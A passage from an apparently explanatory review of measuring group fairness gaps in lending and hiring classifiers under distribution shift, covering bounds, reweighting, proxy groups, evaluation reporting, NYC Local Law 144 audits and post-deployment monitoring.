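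A developer can also use unlabelled records to reset the thresholds for the target. On simulated data where the two groups' base rates changed from 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.30, the original classifier had an absolute RD of 0.106. Setting thresholds for equal selection rates reduced it to 0.023 with the original scores and to 0.020 with scores corrected for the new base rates. The correction made little difference because it preserves the ranking within each group, so a threshold that selects the top 40% selects the same people either way. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%, and the equalized odds gap (here the sum of the two differences) rose from 0.029 to about 0.15.

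### When the assumed shift is wrong

These estimates of accuracy and equalized odds can be badly wrong under another kind of shift. In the earlier recession example, nine good borrowers in group A default but the selection rate stays at 0.50, so the formula gives the old base rate of 0.50 when the true rate is now 0.41. The bank would estimate its accuracy in group A at 90%, but it is 81%. It would also expect equal false positive rates in the two groups, but they now differ by 0.14.

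A covariate shift can produce even stranger results. In the earlier education example, the classifier approved 60% of highly educated women and 10% of other women, and the highly educated share fell from 0.5 to 0.3. Suppose that 70% of the highly educated and 30% of the others would repay, and that within each education level, approval does not depend on whether a woman would repay. In the source, the true positive rate is then 0.45 and the false positive rate is 0.25. In the target, the selection rate is 0.25, so the estimated base rate is (0.25 − 0.25)/0.20 = 0, although 42% of the women would repay.

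An analyst can detect some of these failures by repeating the calculation with different thresholds on the classifier's score. Under label shift, every threshold should give the same base rate, apart from sampling error. This check cannot reveal the recession's effect because the scores have not changed. The bank would need some outcomes from the target to detect it. Asiaee and Aryan leave for future work any shifts that only approximately fit their assumption.

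### When group membership is missing

Many institutions do not record ethnicity or other group attributes, so an analyst may use a proxy, such as a surname or neighbourhood, to estimate each person's probability of belonging to a group. One method assigns everyone to their most likely group. Another counts each person partly in each group, in proportion to those probabilities, so someone with an 80% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.8 of a person in group A and 0.2 in group B.

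Suppose half of a lender's applicants live in neighbourhoods where 80% of people belong to group A, and the other half live where 20% belong to group A. The next table shows two ways the lender could approve 50% of group A and 30% of group B overall.

| How the lender decides | True RD | Most likely group | Divided between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B in every neighbourhood | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
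| Approves 57% of everyone in mostly-A neighbourhoods and 23% in mostly-B ones | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Assigning people to their most likely group puts 20% of them in the wrong one. If the gap is the same in every neighbourhood, these mistakes mix the groups and shrink the estimate. If the gap comes from differences between neighbourhoods, the estimate is too large because it compares whole neighbourhoods, which differ more than the groups do. Dividing people between the groups gives the right answer when group membership makes no difference within a neighbourhood, but otherwise it misses the gap within neighbourhoods.

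Knowing the proxy's accuracy does not solve the problem. In the first row, the analyst could divide 0.12 by 0.6 to undo the mixing and get 0.20. The same correction in the second row would turn 0.33 into 0.56.

Without group records, the analyst in the first row sees only that the lender approves 46% of applicants in mostly-A neighbourhoods and 34% in mostly-B ones. These figures are compatible with any RD from −0.28 to 0.52, depending on who was approved within each neighbourhood. Asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to would narrow this range much more than collecting a larger sample with the same proxy. With 250 people from each group, the margin of error would be about ±0.08, if people's willingness to answer is unrelated to the decisions.

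A shift adds another source of error. If people have moved since the last census, the probabilities for each neighbourhood are out of date, and the estimated gap can change even if the true gap has not.

### With only a description of the target

A developer may have no individual records from the target but know, for example, how many women there have a high level of education. The developer can then reweight the source records to match. Within each group, a person's importance weight is the share of people like them in the target divided by their share in the source. The estimated selection rate is

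Σ (weight × decision) / Σ weight,

where the decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the sums run over the group's source records.

In the education example, the women's weights are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the highly educated and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for the others. Their estimated selection rate is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.25,

and the RD is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, as in the target.

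Chen and colleagues derive this relation for covariate shift, but their proof uses only features and decisions, so the relation holds for the RD under any shift. Estimating accuracy with the same weights does require covariate shift, because it assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome before and after the shift.

The weights must also capture every change that affects decisions. In a variant of the example, highly educated women in the target also earned less, so their selection rate fell and the true RD was 0.13. Weights based only on education would still give an estimate of 0.10.

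Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise, because a few people can count for a large part of the total. A common rule of thumb is

effective sample size = n / (1 + variance of the weights),

with weights that average 1. The women's weights are 0.4 above or below 1, so their variance is 0.16 and the effective sample size is n/1.16. A thousand women therefore count as about 860. The rule is too pessimistic here, since the heavier weights belong to less educated women, whose decisions vary little because the classifier refuses 90% of them.

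The loss is much larger when people who are rare in the source are common in the target. If a kind of applicant makes up 5% of a group in the source and 50% in the target, those applicants get a weight of 10 and everyone else gets about 0.53. The variance of the weights is 4.26, so 1,000 source records count as about 190.

Reweighting fails if some kinds of people in the target are absent from the source, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose a fifth of women in the target have foreign qualifications and none in the source do. The selection rate for women with foreign qualifications could be anything from 0 to 1, so the rate for all women is uncertain by 20 percentage points, however many source records there are. A developer who knows what such applications look like could write realistic examples and run the classifier on them. That would help estimate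 the RD, but it would not show which of these women would repay.

### With only a limit on the size of the shift

If the developer can say only that the population will not change by more than a certain amount, a bound gives the largest gap possible. Chen and colleagues derive one from the importance weights. Write w for a person's weight and h for the decision. The group's selection rate is the average of h in the source and the average of w × h in the target. Since the weights average 1,

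change in selection rate = average of (w − 1) × h = covariance of w and h.

A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of a yes-or-no decision is β(1 − β), where β is the group's selection rate in the source. Adding the largest possible change for each group gives

target |RD| ≤ source |RD| + Σ √( β(1 − β) × variance of w ),

where the sum runs over the two groups.

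In the education example, the men's weights are all 1, so they add nothing to the bound. The women's weights add √(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.16) = 0.19, which makes the bound nearly twice the true RD of 0.10.

The bound is too high here because it allows for weights that follow the decisions as closely as possible. In the example, the weights depend only on education, which predicts the decisions imperfectly. A developer who knows that only education will change can replace β(1 − β) with the variance of the selection rate across education levels. The rates are 0.60 and 0.10 and the levels are equally common, so this variance is 0.0625. The bound becomes √(0.0625 × 0.16) = 0.10, which is exact.

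The developer still has to choose a limit for the variance of the weights, for example by assuming a limit on how much more or less common any kind of person could become. If every kind of woman stays between half and one and a half times as common as before, the variance cannot exceed 0.25, and the bound is 0.24.

For label shift within groups, Chen and colleagues have a simpler bound:

target |RD| ≤ source |RD| + Σ (largest change in base rate) × |TPR − FPR|.

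In the base-rate example, group B's base rate changes by 0.20 and its TPR − FPR is 0.60, so the bound is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, which equals the true absolute RD. The bound is exact because the RD starts at zero and only one group changes.

Both bounds add the groups' changes together even when they would cancel:

| Shift | True absolute RD in the target | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Highly educated share falls from 0.5 to 0.3 among women only | 0.10 | 0.19 |
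| The same fall among both women and men | 0 | 0.38 |
| Base rate rises by 0.20 in group B only | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base rate rises by 0.20 in both groups | 0 | 0.24 |

Chen and colleagues note this weakness. In their simulations of label shift, the bound closely matched the actual change when the groups' selection rates moved in opposite directions, but was too high when they moved in the same direction. Economic downturns often affect both groups in the same direction, so overestimates could be common in practice.

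One of their published formulas gives a bound that is too low because it omits the square root that appears in the general bound. The formula covers applicants who improve their scores to pass a threshold, as in the earlier example where half of those within a distance m succeeded. The variance of the weights in that model is 2m/3. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and only group A responds, with m = 0.2. The group's selection rate rises from 0.50 to 0.60, so the RD becomes 0.10. The published formula caps the RD at 0.03, while the general bound gives 0.18.

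### How the bounds compared with census data

Chen and colleagues tested both bounds on the roughly 1.6 million census records described earlier. Their income classifiers had separate thresholds for women and men, which they varied widely. They then applied each classifier to data from other states, or from the same state four years later.

The covariate bound was useful for only some of the thresholds when applied between states, where the features had shifted most. A similar bound on the gap in true positive rates did better. It was always above the actual gap and was closer to it for accurate classifiers.

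For changes between years, the label-shift bound was too high but of the same order of magnitude as the actual change. Some overestimation is expected if the change was partly a concept shift, as suggested earlier, because the bound assumes that every change in a base rate moves selection rates. If both groups' base rates rose by 0.05 and TPR − FPR was 0.60 in each, the bound would allow the RD to grow by 0.06 even if it had not changed.

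The paper plots the results as surfaces for selected pairs of states and years but does not report how often each bound held. A comparison like this also uses the actual size of the shift. Someone predicting in 2014 would have had to guess how far base rates would move by 2018, and a wrong guess could make the bound too low.

### The worst gap among nearby populations

Importance weights are undefined for any kind of person missing from the source, even if the source includes very similar people. For example, no weight can be calculated for an income of $50,100 if nobody in the source earns exactly that, even if many people earn $50,000. Ehyaei and colleagues avoid this problem with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much people's features would have to change to turn one population into another. Their method finds the largest gap in any population within a chosen distance, called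 the radius, of the sample.

This calculation lets people's features change but not their group or outcome. The shares of each group and outcome therefore stay fixed, so the set of nearby populations excludes any target where base rates have changed. If the radius is large enough, however, the set still includes a population with the same RD as the target, because it has the target's features in each group and differs only in keeping the old base rates.

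In the simplest version, nobody can move farther than the radius. In the worst case for group B, every refused applicant in group A within that distance of the decision boundary becomes approved, and every approved applicant in group B within that distance becomes refused. Suppose the lender's data include 8 such people among the 100 in group A and 6 among the 100 in group B. The RD could then rise from 0.20 to 0.34. If 5 approved people in group A and 4 refused people in group B are also within that distance, the RD could instead fall to 0.11.

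A more flexible version limits the average movement, so some people can move far if others don't move. To find the worst case, the algorithm calculates each person's distance to the boundary, ranks people by how much the gap would change per unit of movement, and moves them in that order until it reaches the limit. Members of a small group rank high because each has a large effect on their group's selection rate. When one group is a small minority, it is therefore harder to certify that the gap will stay small.

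Ehyaei and colleagues tested this version on the HELOC home equity credit data. They drew 1,000 records, trained a support vector machine (a classifier that separates the two outcomes with as wide a margin as possible), and calculated the worst-case gap with a radius of 0.01. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared each result with the same model's gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as intended.

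This experiment did not include a shift, because the samples came from the same dataset that supplied the true gap. It shows that the method can account for the difference between a small training sample and its source, which a developer could also measure with a separate test sample. The paper's main guarantee has the same limitation. It compares the worst-case gap within a given radius of the sample with the gap in the source population, so covering a shifted target as well would require a larger radius.

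The guarantee also requires a radius greater than α/√n, where α is a constant that depends on the model and the confidence level. With 1,000 records and a radius of 0.01, α would have to be below 0.32. A developer who cannot calculate α does not know whether the guarantee applies.

Choosing the radius is the main practical difficulty, because its meaning depends on how the developer measures distance. The developer must decide, for example, how many dollars of income are equivalent to one year of education. The choice between limiting each person's movement and limiting the root-mean-square movement matters just as much. Suppose several of the lender's 200 applicants are 0.05 from the boundary and nobody is closer. If each person can move at most 0.01, nobody crosses and the RD stays at 0.20. If 0.01 instead limits the root-mean-square movement, as in the experiment, the total squared movement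 can reach 200 × 0.01² = 0.02. Moving one person to the boundary uses 0.05² = 0.0025, so eight people can cross, and the RD can rise to 0.28.

A small radius can also allow a large change in the gap. In the root-mean-square version, if people's features lie right up to the boundary, the possible increase in the gap is roughly proportional to the radius to the power of two thirds, so a radius one tenth as large still allows more than a fifth of the increase. A developer could use the distance between two earlier years or two existing sites as a guide to choosing the radius, but the next shift may be larger.

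### Fairness as stability across group mixes

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose a definition of fairness based on what happens when the mix of groups changes. If π is the share of the population in group 1, then

overall selection rate = rate in group 0 + π × (rate in group 1 − rate in group 0).

The slope of this line is the RD, so an RD of zero means that the overall rate does not depend on the mix of groups. If a classifier selects 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, the overall rate falls from 0.80 to 0.40 as π rises from 0 to 1.

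The definition adds control over the overall selection rate, which could matter to a lender with a quota, like the one described earlier. It does not make the RD more stable, because the RD of a fixed classifier does not change anyway when group shares shift.

To keep the overall selection rate close to a chosen level t, Taturyan and colleagues limit the average squared difference between the rate and t over many possible values of π. This average equals the squared RD times the variance of π, plus the squared distance between the average selection rate and t. Limiting it therefore also limits the RD, but the limit has to be strict. If every value of π from 0 to 1 is equally likely, guaranteeing an absolute RD of at most 0.05 requires a limit of about 0.0002, even before allowing for sampling error.

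Their method trains 30 logistic regression models on the same data, reweighted to represent different mixes of groups. It then combines the models' predictions with those of constant classifiers, which approve or refuse everyone, to minimise an upper bound on the loss while meeting the limit. When the mix changed on Adult and COMPAS, this method kept the overall rate closer to t than the competing methods did. On Adult, making the RD small reduced accuracy more with this method than with the others.

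The researchers also trained classifiers on California census data and tested them in 11 other states with different shares of White residents. Their method's selection rate again stayed closest to t but still varied somewhat with the racial mix. The selection rates of two existing methods that limit the gap fell below t in states with a large White share. A change in the mix alone would hardly move the overall selection rate of a classifier with a small RD, so these results suggest that people within the same racial group also differed between states. The guarantee across group mixes does not cover those differences.

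## What should an evaluation report when it measures both accuracy and disparity?

An evaluation records results on particular datasets, whereas bounds and estimates describe what could happen in a new population. It should report the same metrics for each dataset to show where a gap came from.

### One classifier on three sets

In a hypothetical example, a lender trains a classifier under a limit on the risk difference (RD). It then tests the classifier on a held-out set from the same region as the training data and a shifted set from another region, where it plans to open branches.

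| | Training | Held-out | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in groups A and B | 8,000 and 4,000 | 4,000 and 2,000 | 1,200 and 800 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 0.590 and 0.580 | 0.584 and 0.540 | 0.580 and 0.430 |
| RD, A minus B | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.150 |
| 95% interval for the RD | None | 0.017 to 0.071 | 0.106 to 0.194 |
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy of approving everyone | 56.7% | 56.7% | 52.0% |
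| Base rates, A and B | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| True positive rates, A and B | 0.85 and 0.88 | 0.82 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| False positive rates, A and B | 0.20 and 0.28 | 0.23 and 0.28 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The training gap has no interval because the lender tuned the classifier on those records, so the usual formula does not apply. The last five rows require outcomes for everyone, but a real lender sees repayment only from people it approved. It would need extra information, such as a trial in which it approved some applicants at random.

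The RD rises from 0.010 on the training set to 0.044 on the held-out set, and accuracy falls by 3.3 points. Both sets come from the same population, and the interval for the held-out RD excludes 0.010, so the likely cause is tuning to the training sample. The RD rises by another 0.106 (±0.052) from the held-out set to the shifted set. The lender tuned nothing on either of these sets, so this increase measures the effect of the shift, apart from sampling error.

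An evaluation that reported only the training and shifted gaps would show a single increase of 0.14. If the held-out gap had been 0.13, the increase would still be 0.14, but nearly all of it would come from tuning. The lender would then need more training data, or separate data for enforcing the limit. Reweighting the records to resemble the new region would do little to reduce the gap.

The remaining rows help explain the shift. Group A's selection rate barely changed, while group B's fell by 11 percentage points. The fall in group B's base rate accounts for about half of that drop. The classifier would have selected 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.488 of group B at the new base rate if its error rates had stayed at their held-out values, but it selected 0.430. It also selected a smaller share of the people in group B who would repay, so their features must have changed too.

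The classifier's accuracy fell by 2.7 points in the new region, but the accuracy of approving everyone fell by more, so the classifier's advantage over that constant rule grew from 22 to 24 points. Reporting only the classifier's accuracy would make it seem slightly less useful in the new region, without showing that guessing the more common outcome also works less well there.

### What to settle before testing

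The lender could bring the measured RD on the shifted data to zero by lowering group B's threshold until 58% of the 800 people passed. But those 800 people would then have become training data, and the gap among the next applicants would be unknown, so the thresholds have to be final before the test. A lender that intends to reset its thresholds in each region can test that procedure by setting them on half of the region's records and measuring the gap on the other half.

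The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, defines evaluation data as separate from the data used for training, tuning and model selection. A developer who compares 20 models on the test set and picks the best will probably report a score inflated by chance.

An evaluation that compares several years or sites should also report whether the developer retrained the model between measurements. If the developer did, the change in the gap reflects changes in both the population and the classifier, as in the comparison of income classifiers from 1994 and 2018.

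A claim about a training method, rather than one finished model, requires several training runs. For example, five runs with different seeds might give true RDs of −0.06, −0.03, 0.00, 0.04 and 0.05. The average is zero, so the method does not consistently favour either group. But an institution will use only one of these models, and their average absolute RD is 0.036. Reporting only the average would hide the gap that applicants are likely to face, and reporting only the best run would be worse. Changing the seed captures only part of the variation, so runs on fresh training samples are better where the data allow it.

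### Accuracy and disparity as a curve

Most methods for reducing the gap have a setting that controls how strictly they limit it. A stricter setting usually gives a smaller gap and lower accuracy. An evaluation can plot accuracy against the absolute RD for a range of settings, which lets readers compare two methods at the same gap or the same accuracy. Comparing the methods at one setting each is less informative. If one model has 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.08, and another has 74% and 0.01, the difference may come entirely from the settings.

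A curve drawn on held-out data can rank methods differently from one drawn on shifted data, as in this invented example:

| Strictness of the limit | Method X, held-out | Method Y, held-out | Method X, shifted | Method Y, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79%, RD 0.08 | 78%, RD 0.08 | 76%, RD 0.18 | 76%, RD 0.12 |
| Medium | 77%, RD 0.04 | 76%, RD 0.04 | 75%, RD 0.14 | 75%, RD 0.08 |
| High | 75%, RD 0.01 | 74%, RD 0.01 | 73%, RD 0.11 | 73%, RD 0.05 |

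On held-out data, method X is one percentage point more accurate than method Y at every size of the gap between groups. On shifted data, the two methods are equally accurate, but Y's gap is 0.06 smaller along the whole curve. A developer who plotted only the held-out curve would choose X.

A similar reversal occurred in the experiments on Adult, where an ordinary limit gave a smaller test gap than AgnosticFair on the random split but a much larger one on the biased split.

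Each curve should also show the constant classifier and the lottery described earlier, which changes a random share of the unconstrained model's decisions. A method that does no better than the lottery has not found a useful way to reduce the gap. The developer should not use the curve on the shifted set to pick the setting, because the best point on it is partly due to luck. The developer can instead pick the setting on validation data and mark that point on every curve.

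Such curves could also matter in law. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that a large gap may be enough to start an investigation under US employment law, but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. Another question is whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need. Unlike figures for the chosen model alone, a curve that includes the rejected models provides some evidence on that question.

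### Describing the shift

An evaluation needs to report how the researchers made or found the shifted set and how much each important feature shifted. Without this information, a claim that a classifier is "robust to distribution shift" is hard to interpret. In the experiments on Adult, some ways of sampling the training data greatly widened a constrained classifier's gap, while another hardly affected it.

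For the RD, the evaluation has to list those changes separately for each group, because the difference between the groups' changes matters. The clinical guideline requires researchers to compare the distribution of important predictors and outcomes in the development and evaluation data. That comparison gives readers most of the information they need, and splitting it by group would provide the rest.

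### The average set and the worst set

If the lender pooled its held-out and shifted applicants, the selection rates would be 0.583 for the most selected group and 0.509 for group B. Group B's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, would be 0.87 and pass the 80% rule. In the new region alone, the ratio is 0.74, which fails.

Bommasani and colleagues found the same pattern in real hiring decisions. They used records from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an RD of 0.058 and an impact ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by the company's researchers had also found no gap large enough to prompt legal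 scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions, and 82 (10.6%) still did after a correction for multiple testing. These positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, a quarter of the total. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have succeeded. That implies an average gap of 29 percentage points in these positions, five times the pooled RD.

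The 29-point figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected these positions for their large measured gaps. An evaluation that reports its worst set should therefore also give the number of sets tested and correct for multiple tests. The correction used here is meant to keep false findings to about 5% of flagged positions, or roughly four of the 82. Missing data create more uncertainty, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race.

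The company says it tries to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers who inspected seven of its models found that training had included a constraint against adverse impact. Training data came from at least 50 current employees in each role and a random set of profiles from the company's database. Later applicants could easily have differed from both groups, so the gaps could come from a shift or from tuning to a small sample of employees. Bommasani and colleagues do not report training or held-out gaps for the 82 positions, and without them nobody can tell the two causes apart.

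### Does an evaluation need a pass mark?

Du and Wu counted a classifier as fair if its absolute RD was at most 0.05. This threshold is arbitrary, since moving from 0.049 to 0.051 makes no important difference to applicants, and another number would have been just as defensible. The 80% rule is equally arbitrary, and a classifier can satisfy one rule but not the other.

Somebody has to decide whether to use the classifier, and any consistent way of deciding amounts to a pass mark. Stating that mark in advance opens it to criticism. A lender that doesn't do so can look at the results first and then find a reason to accept them.

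Translating an RD threshold into a number of people can make it less arbitrary. If 10,000 members of group B apply each year, an RD of 0.05 means the lender approves 500 fewer of them than it would at group A's rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a refusal harms them and on what other classifiers could achieve, so the threshold may reasonably differ between a mortgage and a marketing email.

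*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives another reason to set the threshold separately for each use. Its audit flags individual hiring decisions when the estimated bias exceeds a threshold. A low threshold overwhelms the human reviewers, while a high one misses harm, and a threshold tuned on one distribution worked poorly on another. The paper recommends using a labelled sample to set a new threshold for each deployment. That sample should be separate from the one used for the final test, or the lender could again fit the threshold to the result.

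Because of sampling error, a test against a threshold can end in a pass, a fail or an undecided result. With a threshold of 0.05, the lender's classifier fails in the new region because the whole interval lies above the threshold. It would pass if the whole interval lay below. On the held-out set, the estimate is 0.044, but the interval extends to 0.071, so the result is undecided.

How an institution treats undecided results, where the interval includes the threshold, can matter more than the threshold itself. Counting them as passes favors small test sets, because a wide interval nearly always includes the threshold. Small institutions are at a disadvantage if undecided results count as failures, because a decisive result can require a large test set. At selection rates near one half, an estimate of 0.03 is clearly below a threshold of 0.05 only if the test set has about 4,800 people in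 each group.

The test that Bommasani and colleagues used combines a threshold of 0.8 with a significance test, but failing it does not show that the true ratio is below 0.8. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 35 of 100 in another. The ratio is 0.70 and the difference is significant (z = 2.1), so the employer fails. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.98, so the data show that there is a gap but not that it is larger than the rule allows.

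### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tools for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish these figures with the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and the source of the data.

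The law does not set a pass mark. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, it requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The rule also does not require reporting of confidence intervals, accuracy or error rates. A tool that recommended applicants at random would get excellent impact ratios, and readers of the published summary could not tell that it was useless.

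The rule requires the auditor to use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use, and allows other test data only if there is too little history for a "statistically significant" audit. Historical data are usually closer to the target population than a developer's own test set. Given this preference for historical data, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) goes too far in criticising the law for letting companies use any dataset from anywhere and any period. However, DCWP confirms that employers may limit the records to one region or period if they explain why, and it has set no requirements for test data beyond an explanation of where they came from. The data requirements also don't exclude records that the vendor used to train or tune the tool, so a published ratio could describe a training gap.

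An employer may also rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributes its own records or has never used the tool. The pooled records can cover dissimilar jobs. Bommasani and colleagues object that pooling different jobs can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics, and recommend measuring each position separately.

Small categories also make impact ratios unstable. One worked example in the rule has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. Their 75% rate ties with that of the 16 Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and the Hispanic men's impact ratio would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75. An auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 are 2.4%, so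 this exception would not apply. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people, even though that is enough people to estimate its selection rate to within about two percentage points. A minimum number of people would make more statistical sense than a minimum percentage.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that DCWP has not said how to judge whether an audit is statistically significant, and that the rule does not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

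For tools that produce a score instead of a decision, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can underestimate bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of the 100 people in each group score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to group A. The two shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews the top 10% of the 200 applicants, it selects 20% of group A and nobody from group B. An evaluation should therefore measure the gap at the threshold the employer uses.

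The law remains in force, but enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a state comptroller's review published in December 2025. DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that DCWP had gained staff and funding and had made algorithmic decision-making one of its priorities. Meanwhile, the city had passed New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit requirements.

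### What a clinical guideline and the federal test require

The clinical guideline covers much of what Local Law 144 leaves out. Its 27 main items, which replaced a 2015 version, govern how researchers report studies of prediction models, not how they build or test the models. A recent review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, still cites it as the updated guideline.

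The federal test that Bommasani and colleagues applied to each position comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures and the guidance that accompanied them.

| | Local Law 144 | TRIPOD+AI | Federal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records from the tool's use, possibly pooled across employers | Development and evaluation data, described separately | Applicants for each job |
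| Results by group | Numbers, selection or scoring rates, impact ratios | Performance in key subgroups | Selection rates and impact ratio |
| Uncertainty | Not required | Confidence intervals | Significance test |
| Accuracy | Not required | Researchers choose and justify the measures | Not needed to start an investigation |
| Differences between datasets | Source and explanation of the data | Setting, eligibility, outcomes and predictors | Not covered |
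| Pass mark | None | None | Impact ratio of 0.8 |

None of the three would produce the lender's full table. The clinical guideline comes closest, since it also requires researchers to justify their sample size, explain how they chose any thresholds, and report any model updates and variation between hospitals. But it does not specifically require selection rates by group, so a study could follow it without reporting the RD. It also does not require a comparison with the majority outcome.

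Researchers do not always report how they addressed fairness. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviewed nine studies of models that read breast cancer pathology reports. Only one fully reported how it had addressed fairness, and six did not mention the subject. Nine studies on one narrow task are weak evidence about clinical research in general.

The federal test's legal standing is uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order questioned the doctrine behind it, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further, arguing that enforcing the doctrine contradicts the Civil Rights Act. If that report is right, passing or failing the test may now be a poor guide to what federal agencies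 will do, although state and city laws still apply.

The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, and its requirements for them were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

### Measuring the gap after deployment

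An evaluation describes only the populations in its test sets, so the lender has to keep measuring after it starts using the classifier. The lender can calculate the RD as soon as it has made its decisions, but it can't calculate accuracy and error rates until borrowers repay or default. A monitoring plan therefore needs two schedules, and a change in the RD will often be the earliest warning.

How often the lender should measure depends on how many people apply. A common planning standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level, which requires a change of about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose the lender receives applications from 200 people in group A and 100 in group B each month, and compares the RD with the held-out result of 0.044.

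| New data | People in A and B | Smallest change in RD it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 200 and 100 | 0.17 |
| One quarter | 600 and 300 | 0.11 |
| One year | 2,400 and 1,200 | 0.06 |

To detect a change of 0.05, the lender would need more than two years of applications. The result on the held-out set has its own sampling error, so even with unlimited new data, a change smaller than about 0.04 would be hard to detect. A larger held-out set before launch makes later monitoring more sensitive.

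Checking more often produces more false alarms. With a separate test each month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is about 71%. Requiring a change of three standard errors reduces that chance to about 6%, but raises the smallest change that a monthly check can reliably detect from 0.17 to 0.24. As a reasonable compromise, this lender could check the monthly figures for sudden jumps, which often come from technical faults, and base its decisions on a year of data updated every quarter.

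*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) shows how a monitor can raise an alarm when the model has not deteriorated. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model to predict which patients will think about or attempt suicide within 30 days. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one such case. In February 2021, the number rose to a median of 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients. For the original patient population, it was 22. Reporting results for the original population beside the total, as the hospital did, separates a change in who is assessed from a change in how well the model works.

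The same paper uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes by different amounts in different groups. It does not specify how large a change should lead a hospital to pause a tool, and warns that a statistically significant change may be too small to matter to patients. It also suggests that small hospitals could monitor their models jointly. This would provide more data on small groups, but the hospitals would also need to keep their separate results because pooled figures can hide a gap at one site.

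The lender can use pass marks as a starting point for deciding when to act. If the whole interval for the RD lies above the mark, the lender has good evidence of a problem and should change the classifier or stop using it. If the interval includes the mark, the lender can extend the period or ask more applicants which group they belong to. Some changes justify an immediate new evaluation whatever the latest figures show, including a new version of the model, a new region, a change in how the application form records income and, for a language model, a change in the prompt. Monitoring only overall performance is not enough, because in the study of veterans' surgery, updates triggered by overall performance narrowed some gaps and left others unchanged.

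After any correction, the lender has to measure the gap again on applicants whose records it did not use to make the change. It also needs to know what would replace the classifier during a pause. If loan officers take over and their decisions have an RD of 0.20, stopping a classifier with an RD of 0.15 would widen the gap.
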